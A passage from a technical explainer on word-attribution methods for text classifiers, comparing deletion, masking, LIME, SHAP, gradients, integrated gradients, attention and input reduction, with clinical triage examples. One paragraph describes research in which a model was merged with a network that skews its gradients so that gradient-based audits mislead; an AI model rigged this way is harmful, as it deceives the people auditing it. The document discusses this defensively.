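Kim and colleagues compared attribution scores computed with input marginalization, the unknown-word token and the padding token. For each method, they replaced the highest-scored words in 700 film reviews with words sampled from BERT, up to 20% of each review, and measured the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means that the method found words that mattered more. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token.

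Pham and colleagues reproduced the result and added two things that the original comparison lacked: plain deletion as a method, and a version of the test that deletes words instead of replacing them. The areas under the curve, where lower is better, were:

| Task and attribution method | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, input marginalization | 0.47 | 0.49 |
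| Film reviews, deletion | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Inference, input marginalization | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Inference, deletion | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Each method scored best on the test that removes words the same way the method does. The original result therefore can't show that marginalization is more faithful, and the same bias can affect any test that removes words.

They then ran tests without this built-in advantage. One removes the highest-scored words from the training and test texts, retrains the classifier and measures the loss of accuracy. With 10% of the words removed from film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when the words were chosen by deletion score and to 76.2% when they were chosen by marginalization score. This was the only significant difference in six such comparisons, and it favoured deletion. In another test they randomised the classifier's last layer, which should change a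 faithful attribution. The sign of the score flipped for 71% of tokens with deletion and 62% with marginalization. Deletion also overlapped more with human highlights on all three datasets, though this overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

To save time, Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely substitutes. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the full method, so the two can differ a good deal on a single text. However, the results were close on the tests run on both versions.

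Their explanation is that a single missing word does little harm. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on inference and 1.1 on the reading task. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. This is only partly reassuring, because accuracy misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same, such as the 0.089 shift from the comma in the fun film.

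Realistic substitutes may be more useful when many words are removed at once. LIME, which estimates word scores from many copies of a text with random words removed, takes out about half the words on average. This lowered the same classifiers' accuracy by between 16 and 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT's top predictions improved LIME in every retraining comparison on film reviews. With 30% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% without the substitutes. The improved scores didn't match human highlights any better.

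### Training the classifier on texts with gaps

The alternative is to leave the gaps and make them familiar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why unfamiliar inputs matter even when the goal is to explain one particular trained model and removing the word clearly caused the change in its output. They argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but the output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

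Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and we explain it by masking. Each word's score is the classifier's output for that word minus its output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. If the classifier gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.30, "superb" scores 0.65. A second training run might give the mask 0.90, and "superb" would then score 0.05, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

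Before changing the training, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of ordinary classifiers. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method and measured accuracy over ten training runs for each model and task. The two best methods were replacing tokens with the mask token and leaving them in place but blocking the rest of the network from attending to them. On film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa, a similar model. Averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This doesn't prove that the substitutes were unusual inputs for the classifier, since a fluent sentence with invented content can also lead to the wrong label.

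One remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of each training text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This raised accuracy on texts with removed words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar vary the amount of masking more widely in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023). They leave half of each training batch intact and mask each text in the other half at its own rate, drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. They found no loss of accuracy on complete texts in 16 datasets, two of them built from hospital records, though training took about twice as long. When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label, but classifiers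 trained with this method did not.

They also tested directly whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the classifiers. The test compares a text's internal representations with those of randomly masked validation texts and rejects the text if the representations differ too much. Only the classifiers trained with masks passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, only that the test didn't detect a difference.

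Leave-one-out was among the most faithful methods on these classifiers, usually ahead of gradient methods. But the faithfulness test also masked words, and this similarity between method and test, which Pham and colleagues warned about, may have favored leave-one-out. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar couldn't check whether mask training made the attributions more faithful, because their measure isn't valid on a classifier trained without masks.

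The technique suits models that already have a mask token. Most large language models don't have one because they learn by predicting the next token. In their Guide Labs paper, Madsen and colleagues count an attribution as faithful only if training covered the kind of change being made, so they move masking into pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct randomly hidden tokens, which gives the mask a learned meaning before anyone trains a classifier. Few hospitals could pretrain a model like this, but they could choose one that was already pretrained this way.

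### The explained model is no longer the original

Training on texts with gaps produces a different classifier, whose attributions don't explain the old one. To use those attributions, a hospital therefore has to validate the new classifier and put it into service, which isn't possible with a vendor's model that the hospital can't retrain.

The new classifier may also use words differently. Training on copies that lack most of their words teaches a model to use whichever cues remain, so it may rely on several redundant cues where the old classifier used only one. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal lowered confidence most. On a dataset of yes/no questions, removing the best sets they found lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary classifiers and by 32 in classifiers trained on text with missing words. They attribute the difference to ordinary classifiers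 overreacting to unfamiliar inputs. Relying more evenly on the words would also make the retrained classifiers lose less confidence, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that is much easier than retraining. It leaves the original model frozen and trains only a linear layer on top of its outputs to counter the distortion that missing features cause. But the corrected outputs are not the ones the hospital's doctors see. And if the layer receives only the raw label scores, it can't distinguish two notes with the same scores, even if the missing word distorted the scores of only one.

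### Choosing a method and checking the ranking

Anyone already planning to train a classifier should probably add masked copies of the texts to the training data, deploy the resulting model, and replace removed words with the mask token when computing attributions. Some copies should have only small gaps, because leave-one-out removes just one word. The copies used by Hase and colleagues are always missing at least half their tokens.

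For a classifier that can't be changed, deletion is a reasonable default for single words, and repeating the test with the mask token is a useful check, especially for negations. When many words are removed at once, as in input reduction, the mask token or blocked attention is safer if the model supports it. Averaging over substitutes is worth the extra work mainly when the goal is to compare the written word with its likely alternatives.

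Whether the choice matters for a given classifier is easy to check: compute the scores in two ways on a sample of notes and compare the rankings within each note. For the triage line, the result might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Method | chest | pain | worried | Sudden | fever | wife | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
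| Mask token | +0.35 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 |

The rank correlation is 0.96, and only "worried" and "Sudden" swap ranks. But "no" has changed sign, which a rank correlation doesn't measure, so the signs need to be checked separately.

Masking something that should not matter, such as a comma, is also a useful check. If masking the comma lowers the confidence by 0.06, then the mask scores of "wife" and "no" are no larger than the effect of an odd-looking input, so they are not evidence about those words. Subtracting 0.06 from every score would be too simple, since a gap in the middle of "chest pain" may disturb the classifier more than a gap between two phrases.

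## Scores from many perturbed copies, gradients and attention

Like leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP remove words and rerun the classifier. But they remove many different combinations of words, so they can give credit to a finding that a note states twice. Gradient methods calculate from inside the network how the output responds to small changes in the input, without removing words. Attention weights are a by-product of the prediction and need no further calculation.

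### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on texts similar to the one in question. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default version for text:

1. Count the distinct words in the text and call the number d. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, then delete s randomly chosen words from the text, including all their repetitions.
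2. Run the classifier on this copy and record the probability of the label.
3. Repeat until there are n copies, 5,000 by default. Give each copy the weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)), where ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the words present in each copy. The fit minimises the weighted squared errors plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the word scores.

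Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words, which a preliminary regression selects.

The weights are meant to keep the explanation close to the original text, but they do so only loosely. A copy missing 10% of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing 90% has 0.02. Many of the texts that determine the scores are therefore missing a large share of their words.

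LIME can still expose gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new posts from the same collection. LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

#### What the scores converge to

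Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. In a long text with a large bandwidth, a word's score is, up to a constant factor, approximately

average output when the word is present − average output when another word is present

The second average covers all the other words. So a word scores highly if the copies that keep it get higher outputs than copies that keep a typical word. If the classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, the method correctly gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0.

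Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear classifiers that read a list of word counts, adjusted for how rare each word is and rescaled to a fixed length. LIME's score for a word came to about 1.36 times its true contribution, because deleting some words makes the rescaled values of the rest larger. The scores rank the words correctly but overstate how much the classifier's confidence would fall if a word were deleted.

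The bandwidth is a bigger problem. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and changing it can reverse a score's sign. In one restaurant review, "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid such settings when they score the tokens of a prompt. They compare the probability of a language model's response given the full prompt with its average probability over all possible tokens at one position, weighted by the model's own probabilities for those tokens. The score of the original token at that position is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. This is leave-one-out with likely substitutes, and it has the same weakness when the missing token is easy to guess.

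#### Why 5,000 copies are few for a long note

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores are accurate if the number of copies grows in proportion to d⁹, among other factors, where d is the number of distinct words. For 30 distinct words, d⁹ is about 20 trillion. This worst-case guarantee is far too pessimistic in practice, since scores from 5,000 copies matched their theory well on reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words. A clinical note is much longer, though, and simpler arithmetic shows the difficulty.

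Suppose a 1,000-word note contains 400 distinct words. The linear model then has 401 unknowns, one for each distinct word plus a constant. 300 perturbed copies provide fewer observations than unknowns, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the data equally well, and the penalty on large coefficients determines which set LIME returns.

With more copies the scores are determined but noisy. Suppose the classifier's outputs scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring the weights, the standard error of each score is then about 0.2 / √((n − d)/6), where the 6 comes from drawing the number of deleted words uniformly:

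| Copies | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 |

If 400 words shared a confidence of 0.94 equally, each would account for 0.0024, a third of the error with 5,000 copies. LIME would still find a word that scores 0.31, like "chest" in the triage line. With 1,000 copies, it could not reliably rank "fever" (0.03) above "wife" (0.01). The weights make the errors somewhat larger, and two runs on the same note will give different scores.

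Few of the copies are close to the original, either. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words from 1 to 400, so only about 12 of the 5,000 copies lack exactly one word. LIME takes about five times as long on this note as leave-one-out, which tests every single-word deletion.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Start with an empty text, add the words back in a random order, and record how much the output rises when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

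φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that excludes word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

In the toy note where either "seizure" or "convulsion" is enough, "seizure" contributes 0.7 if it is added before "convulsion" and nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half the orders, so both words get 0.35. By the same reasoning, "febrile" and "fever" get 0.15 each. This improves on leave-one-out, which gave all four words zero.

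In the other toy note, "stiff" raises the classifier's output by 0.7 only if it is added after "neck". That also happens in half the orders, so the Shapley values are again 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Deleting "seizure" changes nothing, while deleting "stiff" lowers the output by 0.7, yet both words have a Shapley value of 0.35. The value is a correct average over many versions of the note with words removed, but it doesn't predict the effect of either deletion.

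The averaging may explain why "emergency" scored so much higher with KernelSHAP than with leave-one-out in Delaunay's synthetic triage note. "Emergency" adds little when "seizing" is present, but it could add a lot in copies without it.

Lundberg and Lee give a theoretical argument for these values. They show that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions together, which are that the scores add up to the output, that a missing feature gets no credit, and that the scores are consistent. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall. This is a good reason to use Shapley values to divide up credit, but none of the conditions requires a score to match the effect of deleting the word.

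Their user study illustrates the difference. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if both are present, and 0 if neither is. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Leave-one-out gives it −3, since removing the fever raises the score from 2 to 5. Participants divided the credit much more as SHAP does than as LIME does. This is evidence that Shapley values are plausible, but a doctor who wanted to know what would happen to the score without the fever would need the leave-one-out value.

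#### Kernel SHAP

An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every combination of words. The seven-word triage line has 128 combinations, which take little more than a second to run, but a 1,000-word note has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear regression like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if it has no penalty and gives a copy with k of the n words the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

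where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between them. Kernel SHAP runs this regression on a sample of the combinations.

Kernel SHAP's weights differ from LIME's mainly for copies that are nearly empty. In the seven-word line, LIME gives a weight of 0.96 to a copy missing one word and 0.05 to a copy with only one word left, while kernel SHAP gives both 0.14. This difference changes how the methods credit words that interact, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found.

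For the toy models' rules in a long note, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give "seizure" a LIME score of about 0.26 and "stiff" about 0.44 at the default bandwidth. LIME gives more weight to copies near the full text, so its scores fall between those of leave-one-out and SHAP. With equal weights on all copies, both words would score 0.35.

Kernel SHAP estimates its scores from a sample, so it shares LIME's problem with long notes. Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on small decision trees, one of which used only 3 of 100 features. Kernel SHAP's regression needed fewer model runs than sampling random orders to reach the same accuracy. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) added a way to detect when the estimates have converged and to calculate their uncertainty. Anyone who shows kernel SHAP scores for a long note should report that uncertainty, because a score of 0.02 means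 little if its error is 0.03.

#### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP reduces the number of combinations by arranging the words in a tree, where each group is a stretch of neighbouring words. It divides the credit between two large groups, then between the two halves of each group, and so on down to single words. The resulting scores are called Owen values. According to the SHAP software's documentation, an exact calculation needs roughly as many runs as the square of the number of words if the tree is balanced. For a 1,000-word note, that is still on the order of a million runs, or nearly three hours at 10 milliseconds each.

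The grouping can change the scores. Suppose a note contains "seizure", "convulsion" and "fit", and the output rises by 0.6 if any of them is present. Their Shapley values are 0.2 each. If "seizure" and "convulsion" are in the first half of the note and "fit" is in the second, each half gets 0.3, so "fit" scores 0.3 and the other two words score 0.15 each. A reader would think that the classifier relied more on "fit", although the words differ only in position.

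In practice, users limit the number of runs. The method then often leaves credit on a whole group instead of dividing it among the members, according to the SHAP documentation page *Partition explainer*. If the software spreads that credit over the words in a highlighted sentence, those words can all look equally important because the calculation stopped early.

### Gradient times input

A neural network's output changes smoothly with the numbers in its word embeddings, so its gradient can be calculated directly. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each number changes. The simplest attribution multiplies this rate by the number itself and adds the products for each word:

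score(i) = e_i · ∂f/∂e_i

where e_i is the embedding of word i and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

This score approximates the leave-one-out score when the word's embedding is replaced with a zero vector. Moving from e_i to zero changes the embedding by −e_i, so if the output kept changing at its current rate, it would fall by exactly this score. A single gradient calculation covers all the words and takes perhaps as much compute as two or three ordinary runs.

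The approximation fails when the rate changes along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the score is too, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Probabilities flatten in the same way when a classifier is nearly certain. Take a two-label classifier with a confidence of 0.99 and a word that contributes 3 to the log-odds. Removing the word lowers the confidence by 0.16, to 0.83, but gradient times input gives only 0.99 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. If the log-odds are a simple sum of word contributions, the same calculation on the log-odds gives exactly 3. It is therefore better to differentiate the log-odds, even if the report to a doctor uses probabilities.

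### Integrated gradients and their baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat-region problem by averaging the gradient over a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, which should contain no information, to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x_i is one number in the embeddings, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the input of 2 gives the correct total of 1. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding, and the word scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

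In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. Every user should make this easy check, but it only tests how accurately the sum was calculated.

The baseline determines what the scores measure. If the classifier gives "urgent" a probability of 0.94 for the real note and 0.30 for an all-zero baseline, the word scores add up to 0.64. With a baseline of mask tokens that gets 0.60, they add up to 0.34. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the whole prediction. No single baseline can do this for both labels of a two-label classifier, because the two probabilities must sum to one.

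Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a word's score. Suppose the log-odds of urgency are a sum of word contributions, with 2.0 for the embedding of "chest", 0.5 for "wife", 0.8 for the mask token and 0 for a zero vector. With a zero baseline, the scores of "chest" and "wife" are 2.0 and 0.5. With a mask baseline they are 1.2 and −0.3, so "wife" changes from evidence for urgency to evidence against it.

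Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the zero vector for text because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that the zero vector doesn't correspond to any valid text. Most points along the path don't either, since an embedding halfway between zero and "chest" belongs to no word. These scores can therefore also depend on how the classifier responds to unfamiliar inputs.

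Sundararajan and colleagues originally argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved uniqueness under corrected sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. SHAP satisfies many of the same conditions but can give different scores. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path. SHAP gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

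On the toy notes the two methods do agree. To calculate gradients, the rules need values between 0 and 1, so let "x1 OR x2" be x1 + x2 − x1x2 and let "x1 AND x2" be x1x2. The scores are then:

| Method | seizure, convulsion (OR) | febrile, fever (OR) | stiff, neck (AND) | purple, rash (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 each | 0.70 each | 0.30 each |
| Gradient times input | 0 each | 0 each | 0.70 each | 0.30 each |
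| LIME, default bandwidth, long note | 0.26 each | 0.11 each | 0.44 each | 0.19 each |
| Shapley value | 0.35 each | 0.15 each | 0.35 each | 0.15 each |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.35 each | 0.15 each | 0.35 each | 0.15 each |

### Attention weights as scores

Most current text classifiers are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's vector by mixing in vectors from other tokens. The attention weights set the proportions. For token i, the weight on token j is

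a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √m) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √m)

where the network computes q_i from token i and k_j from token j, and m is the length of these vectors. The weights are never negative, and for each i they sum to one.

Edin and colleagues compute attributions from the attention weights in the final layer only. Many classifiers predict the label from the vector of one special token, so a common choice is to use the weights from that token to all the others. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, which users typically average. The scores require no model runs beyond the prediction itself.

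An attention weight has no sign, so it can't show whether "no" counted for or against urgency. It isn't tied to a label either, so the same weights would have to explain both "urgent" and "not urgent". By the final layer, the vector at the position of "chest" contains information from "pain" and the rest of the note, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to attention in older recurrent networks, where a word can also influence the output through the network's memory. As Shilpika and colleagues recount, researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

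### What adding up to the output cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores that add up to the output can give no information about how a model behaves when a feature changes. Their result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

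A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature's value be 1 and its baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Compare three models:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Behaviour near 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | Flat | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | Rises steeply | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | Flat | 0 |

A and B have the same score but respond differently to a small change, while A and C respond identically and have different scores. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the input the user cares about.

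The theorem generalises this to any two ways in which the output might respond as one feature varies within a range, such as rising and falling. If a rule based only on the scores detects the second behaviour in at least 70% of cases for every model that has it, the rule must also raise a false alarm at least 70% of the time for some model that doesn't, and random guessing can match that.

The result requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range being tested. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it, as ordinary neural networks are. The result rules out a worst-case guarantee, so scores may still be informative about the models that training produces.

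Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text, and trained ten networks on each dataset. They used each method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

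The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word. A word's presence has only two values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features only if they have more than a few values. If one word's presence were the only feature, completeness would make its score equal to the leave-one-out score. With several words the two scores can differ, as they did for "seizure" and "stiff", which had equal Shapley values. Integrated gradients works on embeddings, which are continuous, so the theorem applies there. The score of "chest" can't guarantee anything about how the classifier would respond to a slightly different embedding, such as that of a close synonym.

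*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. When a note states the same finding twice, as "seizure" and "convulsion", this result favours scoring the two words together.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model. They prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, the chance of detecting such an effect after n runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five runs, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so for ten features that vary together, they estimate that a detection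 rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Words are easier in one respect, since a deletion has nothing in between to sample. One extra run shows exactly what happens to the confidence without "chest", and three show whether "seizure" and "convulsion" are redundant. But each answer holds only for the edit that was made, and a 1,000-word note has far too many possible edits to try them all. The choice of method therefore depends on which question the reader wants answered:

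| Method | Question it answers | Computation for a 1,000-word note | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How far does the output fall if only this word goes? | 1,001 runs | Gives no credit to repeated findings |
| LIME | How much does this word raise the output in random copies, with nearer copies counting more? | 5,000 runs by default | Noisy scores that depend on the bandwidth |
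| Kernel SHAP | How much does this word add on average if the words arrive in random order? | As many runs as the user allows; 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if every word is scored exactly | Can't tell redundant words from words that need each other |
| Partition SHAP | The same, if neighbouring words arrive together? | On the order of a million runs for exact values | Leaves credit on whole passages |
| Gradient times input | How far would the output fall if it kept changing at its current rate until the word's embedding reached zero? | One gradient calculation | Scores near zero where the output is flat |
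| Integrated gradients | How does the change in output from the baseline to the text divide among the words? | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Scores that depend on the baseline |
| Attention weights | How much of this token's vector did the final layer mix in? | None beyond the prediction | No sign, no label and no account of earlier mixing |

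## Input reduction: removing the least important words

Input reduction starts with the lowest-scoring words, whereas people reading an attribution usually start with the highest. It repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the predicted label stays the same. If the scores reflect what the prediction depends on, the remaining words should be the important ones. Feng and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2018 and found that the remaining words often made no sense to people.

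It works as follows:

1. Score every word by leave-one-out, using the confidence in the label predicted for the full text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score. If some scores are negative, this is the word whose deletion raises the confidence most.
3. If the label is unchanged, return to step 1 with the shortened text. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

For the toy note about a seizure, the output is 0.7 if "seizure" or "convulsion" is present, plus 0.3 if "febrile" or "fever" is present. Suppose the label is "urgent" whenever the output is at least 0.5.

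| Words left | Output | Scores, in the same order | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| seizure, convulsion, febrile, fever | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | seizure |
| convulsion, febrile, fever | 1.0 | 0.7, 0, 0 | febrile |
| convulsion, fever | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.3 | fever |
| convulsion | 0.7 | 0.7 | none, as the label would change |

"Convulsion" scored 0 at the start, yet it keeps the label on its own with an output of 0.7. It remained only because of how the procedure broke the tie in the first row. If the procedure had deleted "convulsion" first, "seizure" would have been left. Input reduction therefore finds a word that leave-one-out missed, but doesn't show that another word would have worked just as well. In the other toy note, input reduction deletes "purple" and "rash" and stops at "stiff neck", because the label depends on both "stiff" and "neck".

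Rescoring after every deletion takes a lot of computation. Reducing a 1,000-word note to one word takes about half a million runs, or nearly an hour and a half at 10 milliseconds each. Feng and colleagues instead used gradient times input, which needs only one gradient calculation per step. They report that it selected the same words for removal, but the two methods may disagree on an untrusted model. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a model with a second network that overwhelms its gradients without affecting its predictions. Gradient-based input reduction then treated unimportant words as important. A hospital auditing a vendor's classifier should therefore rerun it after each deletion rather than rely on gradients.

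Feng and colleagues also used a beam search, which follows several reductions at once, to find the shortest text that keeps the label. They describe this text as potentially the most meaningless. At each step, the search tries deleting each of the five least important words, narrowing to one as the text shrinks from eight words to four. Their results therefore come from the shortest texts the search could find, and a typical short text may behave differently.

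### The 2018 experiments

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks that each have two inputs, and they shortened only one input in each. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, a model decides whether a sentence called the hypothesis follows from another called the premise, contradicts it, or does neither, and they shortened the hypothesis. In VQA, a model answers a question about an image, and they shortened the question.

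The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. The models' accuracy couldn't change, since the procedure only removes a word if the prediction stays the same.

For each task, the researchers then took 200 examples that the model had got right. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones. Workers also chose between each reduced text and a version of the same length with words deleted at random.

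| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the worker's answer and the correct one, and the others are percentages correct. Feng and colleagues call the preferences almost fifty-fifty, which is fair for most rows but not for VQA. The SNLI scores are hard to interpret one label at a time because someone who can't make sense of a fragment may habitually choose "neutral" or "contradiction", which would keep the scores for those labels up and lower the entailment score. Averaged over the three labels, human accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, still above the 33% expected from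 guessing.

Only SNLI is ordinary text classification. Feng and colleagues report similar results on sentiment analysis and a quiz task but give no figures. They chose to present paired inputs because a one-word question is obviously inadequate. A one-word film review, however, may be adequate, since "masterpiece" alone is a good reason for a positive label.

Even in SNLI, some remnants make sense. When the premise describes a man in a black shirt, the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrinks to "blue", the word that contradicts the premise. Other remnants don't make sense, such as "dancing", which is left from "Two man is dancing on the street" when the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street. The model still predicts a contradiction, but its confidence falls from 0.977 to 0.706.

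### Two reductions, step by step

The question about the Broncos' practice site is the clearest case. The passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model chooses the start and end of its answer separately, so each step has two confidences:

| Question | Confidence, start and end | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|
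| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

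After the first deletion, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model still answers "Stanford University" with nearly the same confidence. Feng and colleagues say that the confidence stays high throughout, but it roughly halves when "Where" is deleted. The model apparently relied on the question asking for a place and did not need the name of the team.

Leave-one-out reveals this fault on the full question because it gives "Broncos" the lowest score. If a similar fault appeared only after several deletions, leave-one-out would miss it. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend input reduction as a stress test of the model.

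Their other example is the question in which "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one deletion. That deletion removed "QuickBooks" from "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?" Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity: a deletion barely changes the prediction but greatly changes the attribution. When word b is deleted, the score of word a falls by

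[f(x) − f(x without a)] − [f(x without b) − f(x without a and b)]

If deleting b alone leaves the confidence unchanged, this simplifies to f(x without a and b) − f(x without a). Deleting "advertisement" alone would have lowered the confidence, but deleting "QuickBooks" as well restored it, so the score of "advertisement" fell sharply.

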